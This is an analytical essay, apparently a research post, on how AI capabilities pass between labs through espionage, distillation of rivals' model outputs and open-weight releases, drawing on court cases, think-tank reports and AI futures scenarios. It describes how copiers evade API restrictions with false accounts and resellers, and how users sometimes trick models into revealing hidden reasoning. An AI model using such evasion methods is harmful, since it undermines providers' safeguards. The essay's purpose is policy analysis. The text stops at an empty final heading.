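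The knowledge that moves with staff is hard to measure. Ten junior engineers who change employers may matter less than one person who ran a training team, so a count of moves between American and Chinese labs would be a poor guide to how much knowledge moved. The new employer may also be unable to tell which of a recruit's suggestions came from the old job.

### What has come to court

The best-documented case comes from Google and did not involve a leak of frontier training methods. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and began copying documents in 2022, when an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him. He pasted the material into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted it to PDF files and uploaded them to his own account. Aschenbrenner, citing the case in 2024, said there were probably many more like it and stressed that Google likely had the best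 security of all the AI labs. He thinks Ding was caught only because of other careless acts, such as publicly starting a company in China.

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the trade-secret convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding's sentence was one day short of a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

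The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) names two of them as Zhisuan, the company Ding founded, and MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that gave it seed money. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

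Ding took information about chips and about the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models. It would help a follower use its compute better, but Aschenbrenner worried most about a different kind of secret, a new way of training that lets a model get past the data wall. The two companies Ding worked with weren't among China's leading AI labs. The case is good evidence that one insider could remove thousands of pages from a well-defended company, but it does little to show that such thefts explain why Chinese models trail so closely.

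In October 2026 the FBI arrested a 35-year-old OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on a charge of using a device to intercept conversations. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company had found a recorder plugged into the back of a conference room television. Security footage showed him near the room about six times in September, though he was not authorized to use it, and a camera the company then installed filmed him checking behind the television. OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

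The former OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive conference room has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start in January 2027. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family was recruiting him for a new AI initiative (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial*, 2026, relaying reporting by WIRED). They also say he was days from leaving the country. His lawyers answer that he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, for paternity leave with his family (Ortutay and Marcelo, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, 2026). The judge granted him bail in November, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*).

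Even if the charge is proved, nobody has shown that any technical method leaked. The case does suggest that Dean's count of people with access is too narrow a measure of risk. The engineer worked on OpenAI's product team and was not allowed in the room, but a microphone there would have picked up whatever executives discussed. The case also concerns a country that neither Dean nor Aschenbrenner treats as a serious contender. OpenAI found the device within days of its installation, which is faster than the essay's description of lab security would suggest.

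Dean's figures imply that about 20 people leak from the leading American company to China in 2026. The public record contains no confirmed case. This is only weak evidence against his estimate, because successful spies never appear in court and prosecutors may prefer to watch known spies rather than charge them, but it doesn't support the estimate either. In a forum discussion of the essay in March 2026, a commenter called Linch made a similar point, doubting that there should already be enough evidence to judge Aschenbrenner's claims about espionage.

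### Did open models fall far behind?

Aschenbrenner also made a forecast that is easier to check. He expected the gap between the leading labs and openly available models to widen a great deal once those labs stopped publishing, giving a few American labs an advantage equivalent to 10 or 100 times more compute. Open models were fairly good in 2024 because, until a couple of years before he wrote, labs had published nearly everything, including the basic design of language models and the rules for balancing a model's size against its training data.

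Two retrospectives from 2026 count this as his clearest or most consequential error, and both relied heavily on AI. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, had Anthropic's Claude compare the essay's claims with evidence up to March 2026 and had Google's Gemini criticise the results twice. In Claude's assessment, spending on data centres and gains in algorithmic efficiency were ahead of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, but he had failed to foresee independent Chinese innovation and the success of open models. In the discussion below the post, Claude also cited Ding's conviction as confirmed espionage, but the judge threw out the espionage counts five months later.

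The other is Edison's *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), published on the same forum in June, which Edison says is probably more than 30 percent AI-generated. Edison rates three of the essay's eight predictions as on track, four as open or too early to judge, and one, that open models would fade, as wrong. Edison puts two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, about three to six months behind the best closed ones, at a fraction of the price. Two months later, Scott Alexander estimated the lag at about six months, which supports the upper end of that range.

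A six-month gap can be expressed as a difference in compute. Aschenbrenner expected chips and algorithms each to contribute half an order of magnitude a year, which makes a year of progress a tenfold gain and six months a little over threefold. That threefold gain covers the leader's whole advantage, in hardware and methods together. If the leader's secret methods alone were worth ten times more compute, a follower would need about three times the leader's hardware to be only six months behind. Chinese labs have much less. So in mid-2026, either the leading labs had no such tenfold advantage in methods over the best open developers, or the followers were making up the difference in some other way, such as by distillation. Unreleased models could make the true gap longer.

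Some readers disagreed with Edison's verdict. One commenter said that open models are far behind the frontier, that investors are clearly betting on a lasting advantage for closed ones, and that the gap is too wide for open models to make an arms race less urgent. Edison replied that investors may be paying to be first, even if everyone else catches up soon afterwards. If anyone can download a nearly equal model months later, locking down the labs delays rivals but doesn't deny them the capability.

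That reply supports the case for secrecy more than it seems to, because Aschenbrenner wanted secrecy to provide time. His example of how to use a lead is six extra months of alignment research. A six-month gap falls between the one or two months he feared and the one or two years he hoped for. It would be useful if the policy is meant to leave time for safety, though a poor result if the policy is meant to keep a rival from ever having AGI.

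Both retrospectives also leave out a condition in the original forecast. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be far ahead "unless they instantly leak the algorithmic secrets", and elsewhere he predicted that they would leak them. Given how bad he thought security was, he should have expected a small gap. JoshYou, one of Harris's commenters, similarly thinks that Chinese companies are much more competitive than they were in 2024, even allowing for distillation, and that this counts somewhat in favour of the essay.

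This condition makes Aschenbrenner's forecast very hard to refute, because a wide gap would have shown that secrets matter and a narrow one can be blamed on leaks. To support him, someone would have to show that followers caught up because of leaks, and there are at least two other strong explanations. One is the followers' own research. DeepSeek has introduced new methods, including a cheaper way for a model to keep track of earlier text and a finer division of the network into specialised parts. Edison, citing the research group Epoch AI, counts these as real innovations. They show that the company can do original research, though not that it never benefited from anyone else's.

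Distillation is the other competing explanation. Another commenter, huw, argued that China has no frontier labs, only labs that distil other people's models, and that this may be cheaper and easier than espionage. Claude replied that this was too strong, given DeepSeek's research, but accepted that Chinese labs had collected millions of conversations with Claude. Edison would reconsider the verdict on open models if someone showed that distillation accounts for much of their performance and the leading labs then managed to block it.

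## When is copying a rival's outputs enough to keep up?

Edison's condition raises two questions that people argued about throughout 2026: how much of Chinese models' performance comes from distillation, and whether American labs could stop it. A follower can distil a rival's model with only a customer's access to it, without spying or stealing files.

### How a lab copies a model it can only query

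A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. In the original form of distillation, from 2015, a "student" model learns to match all of a "teacher" model's probabilities. If the teacher gives "Paris" 90 percent and "Lyon" 4 percent, the student learns both numbers. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this isn't possible through an API, which doesn't give customers the necessary information. Labs train on the finished answers instead, and he thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for that.

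A lab copying a rival's outputs begins by choosing prompts. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a developer can target particular skills through what it asks and how often. A lab that wants its model to program better sends the rival's model many varied programming tasks.

A follower collects the rival model's answers and, where it can, the reasoning behind them. Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and a model trained on this reasoning can learn the method as well as the answer. Many American developers hide the reasoning, although CNAS says that users can still sometimes trick models into revealing it.

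OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to train competing models. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that the American companies treated the copying they detected as a breach of their terms of service. Labs that copy outputs get around blocks with false accounts and resellers, which hide who is asking and spread the requests among several providers, so no single provider sees the whole campaign.

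The lab next turns the answers into training data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this on a small scale in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba's researchers later used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before using it to train smaller Qwen models.

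Finally, the lab tests the student on new problems, because training on a teacher's outputs can make the student worse. Lambert says researchers have often seen this happen with a particular teacher, for reasons that are hard to predict.

Answers copied from a rival are most useful in supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to imitate good solutions. The other two stages are pre-training, in which it learns general knowledge by predicting the next token across much of the public internet, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own successes. CNAS argues that a stronger model can help with these stages too, by writing extra text for pre-training, removing bad data or grading the weaker model's attempts.

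### What the student learns

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, defines distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) as a transfer of skills to a smaller model "with minimal performance loss". The loss depends on the skill and on the size of the smaller model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with versions of Qwen2.5 trained on R1's outputs. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are the learned numbers a model uses for each token.

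| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student solves most of the MATH problems but does only a little better than guessing on GPQA, where each question has four possible answers. Some of every student's score comes from Qwen's pre-training, so the table doesn't show how much the students gained from R1's outputs. The conditions were also favourable, because R1's reasoning is open to read, while an API would usually hide a model's reasoning.

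Epoch estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score by several times on GPQA and by more than a hundred times on MATH. There is less evidence across a wider range of skills. Olmo 3, an Allen Institute model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size while using a sixth as many tokens. Epoch treats that as an upper limit on the savings from distillation because other improvements may have contributed. Distilled models also tend to do worse on factual recall, and Epoch would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad abilities.

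A follower therefore needs a fairly large and well-trained base model. It can download one, as the Jiao Tong team did, but it would have to pre-train its own to get a better one. Distillation data is less of an obstacle, since about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, while pre-training takes trillions.

Distillation also reduces the follower's need for chips, because the rival's servers generate the data. Lambert thinks this is a large part of the appeal for Chinese labs, which often have money but can't buy enough chips. The follower still has to train and run the student model on its own hardware.

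### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 paper gives distillation a larger role than the other main scenarios do. Both of its versions of 2028 begin with Chinese labs that have excellent researchers but too few chips, and whose models are at least several months behind American ones. Anthropic attributes the labs' closeness to chips they smuggle or rent abroad, and to American models, which they use to train their own models and to help with research.

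In one version, the US government closes both routes. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing, so when American labs release a much stronger model that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic thinks this leaves time to set rules for AI and strengthens the United States' position in safety negotiations with China.

In the other version, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens its controls. Chinese models are a few months behind and approaching parity. China adopts AI faster across its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap models running on Huawei hardware to poorer countries. The paper's introduction has China "even overtaking America", which distillation can't easily explain. Epoch argues that copying mainly helps a lab catch up, and that a lab could only get ahead by innovating faster itself.

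Anthropic's argument depends mainly on compute. It cites estimates that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, and that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. It expects this advantage to compound because more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better methods, and because AI increasingly does the research. Anthropic says curbing distillation could "materially extend" the lead but doesn't say by how many months.

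Anthropic's two scenarios change chip policy and distillation policy together, so they can't show what either would do alone. Aschenbrenner's growth rates, which equate a year of progress with a tenfold gain in effective compute, allow a rough separation of the two effects. At that rate, an 11-fold compute advantage with equal methods is worth a little over 12 months, the lower end of Anthropic's range. A 24-month lead would need about a hundredfold advantage, so the upper end depends on the compounding.

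Epoch guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap "several times" smaller but doesn't close it, though it calls this guess weak. If "several" means three, distillation saves a follower about six months, and the remaining threefold gap leaves it another six behind. A gap of around tenfold is realistic, since Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates the American compute advantage at about nine to one.

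The observed lag is close to that result. Just Security puts it at about seven months on average since 2023. A commenter replying to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, calculated that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, had a score that an OpenAI model had first passed six months earlier. But this agreement is weak evidence for distillation, because a threefold gain from smuggled chips or better Chinese methods would produce the same lag.

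On these numbers, if distillation ended and the compute gap stayed at tenfold, China's lag would grow from about six months to a year. Selling China enough chips to cut the gap to threefold would cancel that increase. This supports Anthropic's emphasis on chips, but also means a ban on distillation alone would probably not produce the 12-to-24-month lead.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its request that Congress declare distillation attacks illegal. A ban would protect its business from cheaper Chinese models whether or not the attacks explain most of China's progress.

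### What American agencies and think tanks found

In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they describe the copying as the "core" of the companies' development strategy and say it shortened development times and cut costs.

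The agencies base the word "core" on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is good evidence that the companies running them valued the data, but weaker evidence of how much their models gained from it. The advisory also isn't fully independent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's claims, since Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that both strongly supported the investigation.

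One of its lists also contains an error. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used 12 American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and given the wrong end date. Either way, the list can't show which American model contributed to which Chinese one.

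The best public figures come from Anthropic's own disclosures, compiled in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another Washington think tank. SCSP stresses that these are a company's allegations, not independent counts. The last column of the table assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, as Lambert does.

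| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |

The Allen Institute used about 20 billion tokens to fine-tune Olmo 3. By that standard, MiniMax and Alibaba collected enough from Claude to make a real difference to fine-tuning. DeepSeek, the best-known of the accused companies, collected far less.

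CNAS overstates this evidence. It argues that even a third of the February total for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax is "orders of magnitude" more than the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. A third would be about 8 to 21 times as much, and DeepSeek's actual share was less than 6.4 billion. CNAS is right, though, that the disclosed campaigns are probably not the only ones.

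CNAS mainly infers that distillation helps from how companies behave. Skilled firms in a very competitive market put a lot of effort into copying, and CNAS says it would be "a remarkable strategic error" if this brought no benefit. MiniMax, for example, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. CNAS also quotes a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese companies to break free from their reliance on shortcuts. This is good evidence that copying helps, but it doesn't show whether distillation shortens the companies' lag by one month or ten.

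There appears to be no public measurement of how much distillation contributes to the six companies' performance. According to CNAS, measuring this would require training the same Chinese model with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and need data that only the companies have. Comparing test scores doesn't answer the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, but that could be because those skills are easier to copy or because Chinese labs concentrate on them.

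SCSP reaches a similar conclusion from a chart of the best American and Chinese scores on Epoch's index, which combines more than 50 tests. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew to about 9 by November 2025. According to the advisory, more Chinese companies were starting to copy during that year. The gap might have grown more without the copying, and SCSP says the scores can't be used to separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation.

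### Chinese replies and American policy

Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. An American official cited by AsiaOne said that, at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. The American official also said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

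In the documents Reuters reviewed, Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for industry but doesn't instruct companies to copy American models. A commentary from Fudan University treats the American campaign as a new round of technology controls. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

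In April 2026, before the advisory, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in a memorandum that copied products can "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, ASIS International reports. This was a weaker claim than the agencies later made. Also in April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish the companies responsible for the copying.

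Distillation itself is not illegal. Using false credentials may be a crime, but the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat an AI model's answers as goods under its export rules. CNAS recommends sanctions, first on resellers and later on the Chinese developers if they continue. It also wants the government to confirm that American companies can share warning signs with one another without breaking privacy or competition law. The security agencies also recommend sharing warning signs, and suggest that companies subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers to make the data less useful.

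### The sceptics' case

Lambert accepts that the copying happened and that Anthropic has reason to be concerned, but he doesn't think it is crucial to Chinese labs' abilities. He thinks copying can quickly improve a lab that hasn't yet built its own training process for a skill, but helps much less once the lab has one. He expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have had a negligible effect on its next model, and thinks they were probably the work of a small team.

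His main technical argument concerns reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of the improvement in the best models. A model has to learn from its own attempts, so the follower must generate them on its own chips, which takes most of the compute. According to Interconnects, Z.AI fine-tuned GLM-5 and then put it through three separate rounds of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, for acting as an agent and for general skills. Copied answers would fit most naturally into the fine-tuning.

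*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that copied data mostly gives a model a start, because a model must solve at least a few problems before reinforcement learning can improve it. It argues that further progress depends on good practice tasks, reliable checking of answers and difficult engineering, which a lab has to provide for itself. DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning from a pre-trained model, without any starting examples. This was less efficient and the resulting model was a little odd, but it worked.

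The Zyphra researcher also argues that Western labs do something similar with people, paying experts large sums to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese labs take much the same material from Western models because it is cheaper. If American companies cut them off, Chinese labs could hire Chinese experts.

Other sceptics point to the performance of Chinese models. dualuse's *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* tested models on ten tasks that involved finding and exploiting non-public security flaws. Several Chinese models accused of copying Claude Opus 4.6 regularly outperformed it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came first on a coding leaderboard run by the testing company Arena, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Arena's chief executive told The Information that this challenged the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from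 American ones.

These results count against the idea that a copy must be worse, but they don't rule out distillation. Lambert notes that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model once overtook the larger Opus, partly because Sonnet had learned so well from it. The advisory accuses Moonshot of using significant amounts of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. According to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Moonshot admitted to a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5. A leaderboard may therefore have made the two look closer than they are.

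In a later essay, summarised in bayesiansapien's *The Distillation Panic* (2026), Lambert also objects to the term "distillation attacks". He says it confuses a method every lab uses with abuses such as faking an identity, and that this confusion is producing rules that could hurt American companies building on Chinese models. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) reports that prominent American developers already build on Chinese models.

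In reinforcement learning, a student model must make its own attempts, but a stronger model can still write the practice problems and grade the answers. CNAS expects this help to matter more as tasks get longer and harder to check. Lambert thinks live grading is unlikely when a lab's access to the stronger model is scattered across thousands of accounts. The lab could still collect grades in advance and train its own grader on them.

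The sceptics are most convincing when they argue that Chinese labs could continue without American models, and DeepSeek's experiment suggests that they could. But a scenario depends on how long the labs would take to adapt. CNAS says China's industry for expert data and practice tasks is underdeveloped, while the Zyphra researcher thinks it could grow quickly. A six-month delay would matter little to a Chinese lab over a decade, but it would roughly double the present gap.

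### Models that are not for sale

A follower can distil only models it can query, so a lab that relies on distillation alone must lag the leader by some minimum time. If the leader keeps each model in-house for six months and the follower needs three months to collect data and train, the follower will be at least nine months behind the leader's best system. If the leader releases each model immediately, the minimum falls to three months. The follower can shorten the lag with its own research.

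*AI 2027* shows how quickly a lab that relies on copying can fall behind. OpenBrain has Agent-3 from March 2027, but the public gets only the weaker Agent-3-mini, in July. OpenBrain's multiplier on algorithmic progress rises from 4 to at least 10 in between, so the four-month delay is worth roughly 16 to 40 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. A lab that distilled Agent-3-mini on the day of its release would be learning from a reduced version of a model that OpenBrain had already used for months to build a better one.

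In Anthropic's second scenario for 2028, Chinese labs rely partly on American companies continuing to sell models near the frontier, so the outcome depends on those companies' decisions as well as on government policy. Anthropic also wants the government to promote exports of American AI, but more customers in more countries would make copiers harder to detect.

Companies have already withheld some models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and combine software flaws by itself, only to selected partners. Epoch thinks leading labs could do this more often. Lambert thinks companies would offer their best models only inside their own products if copying became an extreme danger. In February 2026, though, he doubted that any leading lab would give up its API soon, because customers expect one.

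A company could have less reason to sell a model once the model is worth more as a researcher than as a product, as Agent-2 and Agent-3 are to OpenBrain in AI 2027. But a company that needs revenue from customers to buy chips would still find it hard to withhold its best models. It could sell a model a few months late, hide the model's reasoning or check customers more strictly, which would weaken distillation without ending it.

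A slowdown by the leader would also affect how much followers can gain by copying. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish Chinese capabilities based on domestic chips, talent and data from those that come from the United States. They pay particular attention to distillation because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to fix. mtslive's *America First* points out a tension between fearing that China would overtake a slower United States and believing that China advances by copying American models. If copying explains most of China's progress, an American pause would slow both countries, at least once Chinese labs had learned what they could from the models already on sale.

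An AI company that stopped selling its best models could still have them stolen, and a determined rival would have more reason to try.

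## Which scenarios rely on openly released models?

A follower doesn't need to steal or distil a model if its developer publishes the weights. The leader can't control whether its rivals publish their weights. Suppose one company is six months behind the leader and a country's best lab is two years behind. If the company publishes its weights, the country is also six months behind as soon as it gets the model running. The company loses its eighteen-month advantage over the country and gets no closer to the leader. Open release therefore matters most in scenarios with many parties at different distances behind the leader, and least in a close race between two.

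### Open models in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* mentions open models in one sentence of its main plot. In early 2026, several public models match or beat Agent-0, OpenBrain's public model from late 2025, and one of them has open weights. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, a stronger model it had been using for its own research. No other open model appears in 2026 or 2027.

Removing this open model from the story would change nothing, because closed models from other companies had also matched Agent-0. Adding another open model later wouldn't help China much. In July 2027 the trailing American companies release models that come close to OpenBrain's automated coder from January. If one of them had published its weights, DeepCent would have gained a model slightly worse than the Agent-2 it stole in February. Russia, which failed to steal Agent-2, and every country without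 a strong AI company would have gained far more, but none of them is a contender in the story.

The scenario shows why someone might worry about open weights. Before OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in July, an outside evaluator trains it on public data about biological weapons and finds it alarmingly good at guiding amateurs. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. OpenBrain keeps the weights on its own servers, and no character asks when a follower will publish a similar model.

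### The objection and Kokotajlo's replies

The critique *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…* objects that AI 2027 leaves out open models without explaining why. The critic would accept a scenario in which open models disappear if it gave a reason. At the time, Meta was committed to publishing its models, OpenAI was preparing an open release, and Epoch AI put open models only about a year behind the best closed ones. The critic also wrote that AI 2027 never mentions an open-weight model, overlooking the one in its early 2026 section, but that model gets a single sentence, which hardly answers the complaint.

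Most of the post is about the dangers of open models. North Korea, Iran or Russia may never train a frontier model, but each could run one that is a year old. The critic also thinks a slowdown could make open models riskier by delaying AI systems strong enough to defend against them.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the comments that his team had thought about this "a little bit" and that he wasn't confident. He could imagine a minor lab publishing the equivalent of the February 2027 model some time in 2028, though he doubted this was certain, given the risks. He argued that by then superintelligent systems would be working throughout the economy and the military, and would probably discover a terrorist group building a weapon with the older model. In the race ending, he expected OpenBrain's side to strike first at any group or company that seemed a real threat. He left such strikes out because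 space was short and probably no group would be threatening enough.

Another comment in the thread was blunter about the lead, with the claim that a year is so long during an intelligence explosion that "it means irrelevance". When the critic asked for evidence, Kokotajlo pointed to the research published with AI 2027, which forecasts how fast AI will speed up its own development.

The scenario's numbers support him. OpenBrain's progress multiplier is 4 in March 2027, 10 in June, 25 in August and about 50 in September. If each figure holds until the next, OpenBrain does roughly nine years of ordinary algorithmic research between the start of March and the end of September. A lab that published the equivalent of Agent-2 a year late could not catch up. If the multiplier stayed at 3 all year, though, the same lab would be only three years of ordinary research behind, and a breakthrough or a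 leak might close much of that gap.

This reply is more convincing about the lead than about safety. The critic points out that Safer-3, OpenBrain's model in February 2028, can plan the release of an artificial organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. If openly released models lag by a year, anybody could download that ability in early 2029. Kokotajlo answers that superintelligent systems would by then know how to stop the organism or protect people from it. He also thinks few groups want to build such weapons, and says he would worry much more if someone showed him ten groups that lacked only the expertise. His answer depends on the leader being far ahead and using its systems widely for defence, so a leader that slowed down or kept its best systems out of use would offer less protection.

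A different commenter challenged the idea that a big compute advantage protects a lead. Other developers had copied the training behind reasoning models within months, sometimes for under $5,000. If the next major advance were as cheap to copy, a lab could download an open model and add the advance to it. The commenter also thought gains from larger training runs were fading, and someone replied nine months later that progress hadn't slowed. But the argument about cheap copying doesn't depend on whether those gains were fading. AI 2027 avoids the problem because OpenBrain keeps its methods mostly secret and discovers new ones faster than anyone can copy them.

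### Five futures from the Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations chose its five scenarios by varying how fast AI improves and whether one actor or several control the most advanced development. Each scenario has two endings. Several scenarios feature the same fictional companies, including FrontierAI, the American leader; OmniAI, an American company known for publishing its model weights; and UnboundAI, a Chinese rival.

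| Scenario | What happens to open models | How followers get capability |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Companies publish older and smaller models, and in one ending OmniAI publishes a model near the frontier | They download models and adapt them |
| Big AI | OmniAI stops publishing its best models and the US restricts large releases | Most fall behind; in one ending a European company trains its own |
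| Diplomacy | The US and China ban the release of models trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP | They get safety research, but the best models stay with a few companies |
| Arms race | Chinese companies stop publishing weights | China steals weights from FrontierAI |
| Take-off | FrontierAI and UnboundAI both publish powerful models | They download models that are months behind the best |

Plateau is the scenario in which open release helps Europe most. AI companies run short of good training data, investors lose interest in ever-larger models, and some companies publish older models or versions small enough for a laptop. European developers build on these models while American investment stalls, and one country's top company almost matches the American and Chinese leaders by the end of 2025. Downloading is a good way to catch up here because the best models barely improve from year to year, so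 older ones remain almost as useful.

Plateau's darker ending depends on a single open release. In 2027 FrontierAI gambles on a huge training run and gets an agent that can work reliably for long periods. Rivals hire away its researchers and learn its methods. Four months later OmniAI has a comparable model and publishes the weights. It withholds the software that makes the model a reliable agent, but open-source groups quickly write a replacement. It also adds protection against harmful retraining, which a research group breaks by December. Hackers use uncensored copies to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. The United States, the EU and China then ban publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

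In that ending, researchers who move from FrontierAI to OmniAI bring the method with them, and OmniAI then releases the weights of the resulting model to everyone. The hackers would have had to use weaker models if OmniAI had kept the weights private, and OmniAI might not have had such a dangerous model to release without those researchers.

Take-off also centres on open releases, though its AI improves very quickly. UnboundAI trails only the top three American labs by mid-2026, using efficient algorithms to make up for scarce chips. American officials worry that China will become the world's default supplier of AI, so in late 2027 FrontierAI publishes an agent trained largely with public methods. The model is already five months out of date, so FrontierAI gives away little of its lead. Two days later UnboundAI publishes its own models, and the best one beats FrontierAI's at software engineering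 but lags in general reasoning. By late 2028 the American government has largely given up hope of a decisive advantage.

UnboundAI reaches that level through its own research, so its releases show Washington how close it is but don't help it catch up. Countries further behind gain much more. By early 2027 Europe has already lost interest in building its own leading AI company because good Chinese open models are available. In early 2029 UnboundAI publishes the two smaller versions of Sage, its superintelligent system, partly out of fear that American companies will dominate. A terrorist group then uses a copy with its safeguards removed to plan a virus attack, which kills a few people before a lockdown stops it.

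Kokotajlo's argument that fast progress makes open models irrelevant doesn't fit Take-off well. Research at FrontierAI and UnboundAI becomes three times as fast in 2027, far below the 50-fold speed-up in AI 2027, and the publisher is close behind the leader instead of a year behind. To leave out open models, a scenario needs both a very fast takeoff and publishers who are well behind.

In the Centre's other scenarios, companies or governments choose to close models. In Big AI, OmniAI closes its models because its investors want to charge for its best work and its latest open release disappoints. Deepfakes of the President made with open models then help persuade Washington to restrict the release of large open models. In one ending, the American rules apply only within the United States, and a European company trains a competitive model. In the other, cloud providers anywhere must refuse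 to host the training of large open models, and American companies can threaten to leave Europe, which has no good alternative.

In Diplomacy, the two governments ban the release of powerful weights because terrorists could use them and because each side can check the other's compliance. In the less hopeful ending, the ban also limits academics and foreign safety institutes to testing their ideas on older models, which may not be capable enough to hide deception.

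Arms race closely resembles *AI 2027*. China merges its AI companies, moves researchers to a guarded zone, waits for a better American model and then steals it. The Centre thanks Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another author of *AI 2027*, for comments, so the resemblance isn't independent support for either story. In Arms race, China stops publishing weights in the second half of 2026, which cuts off European developers who had built on Chinese releases. In reality, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, so at least one of China's leading labs was still publishing.

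### How far open models trail

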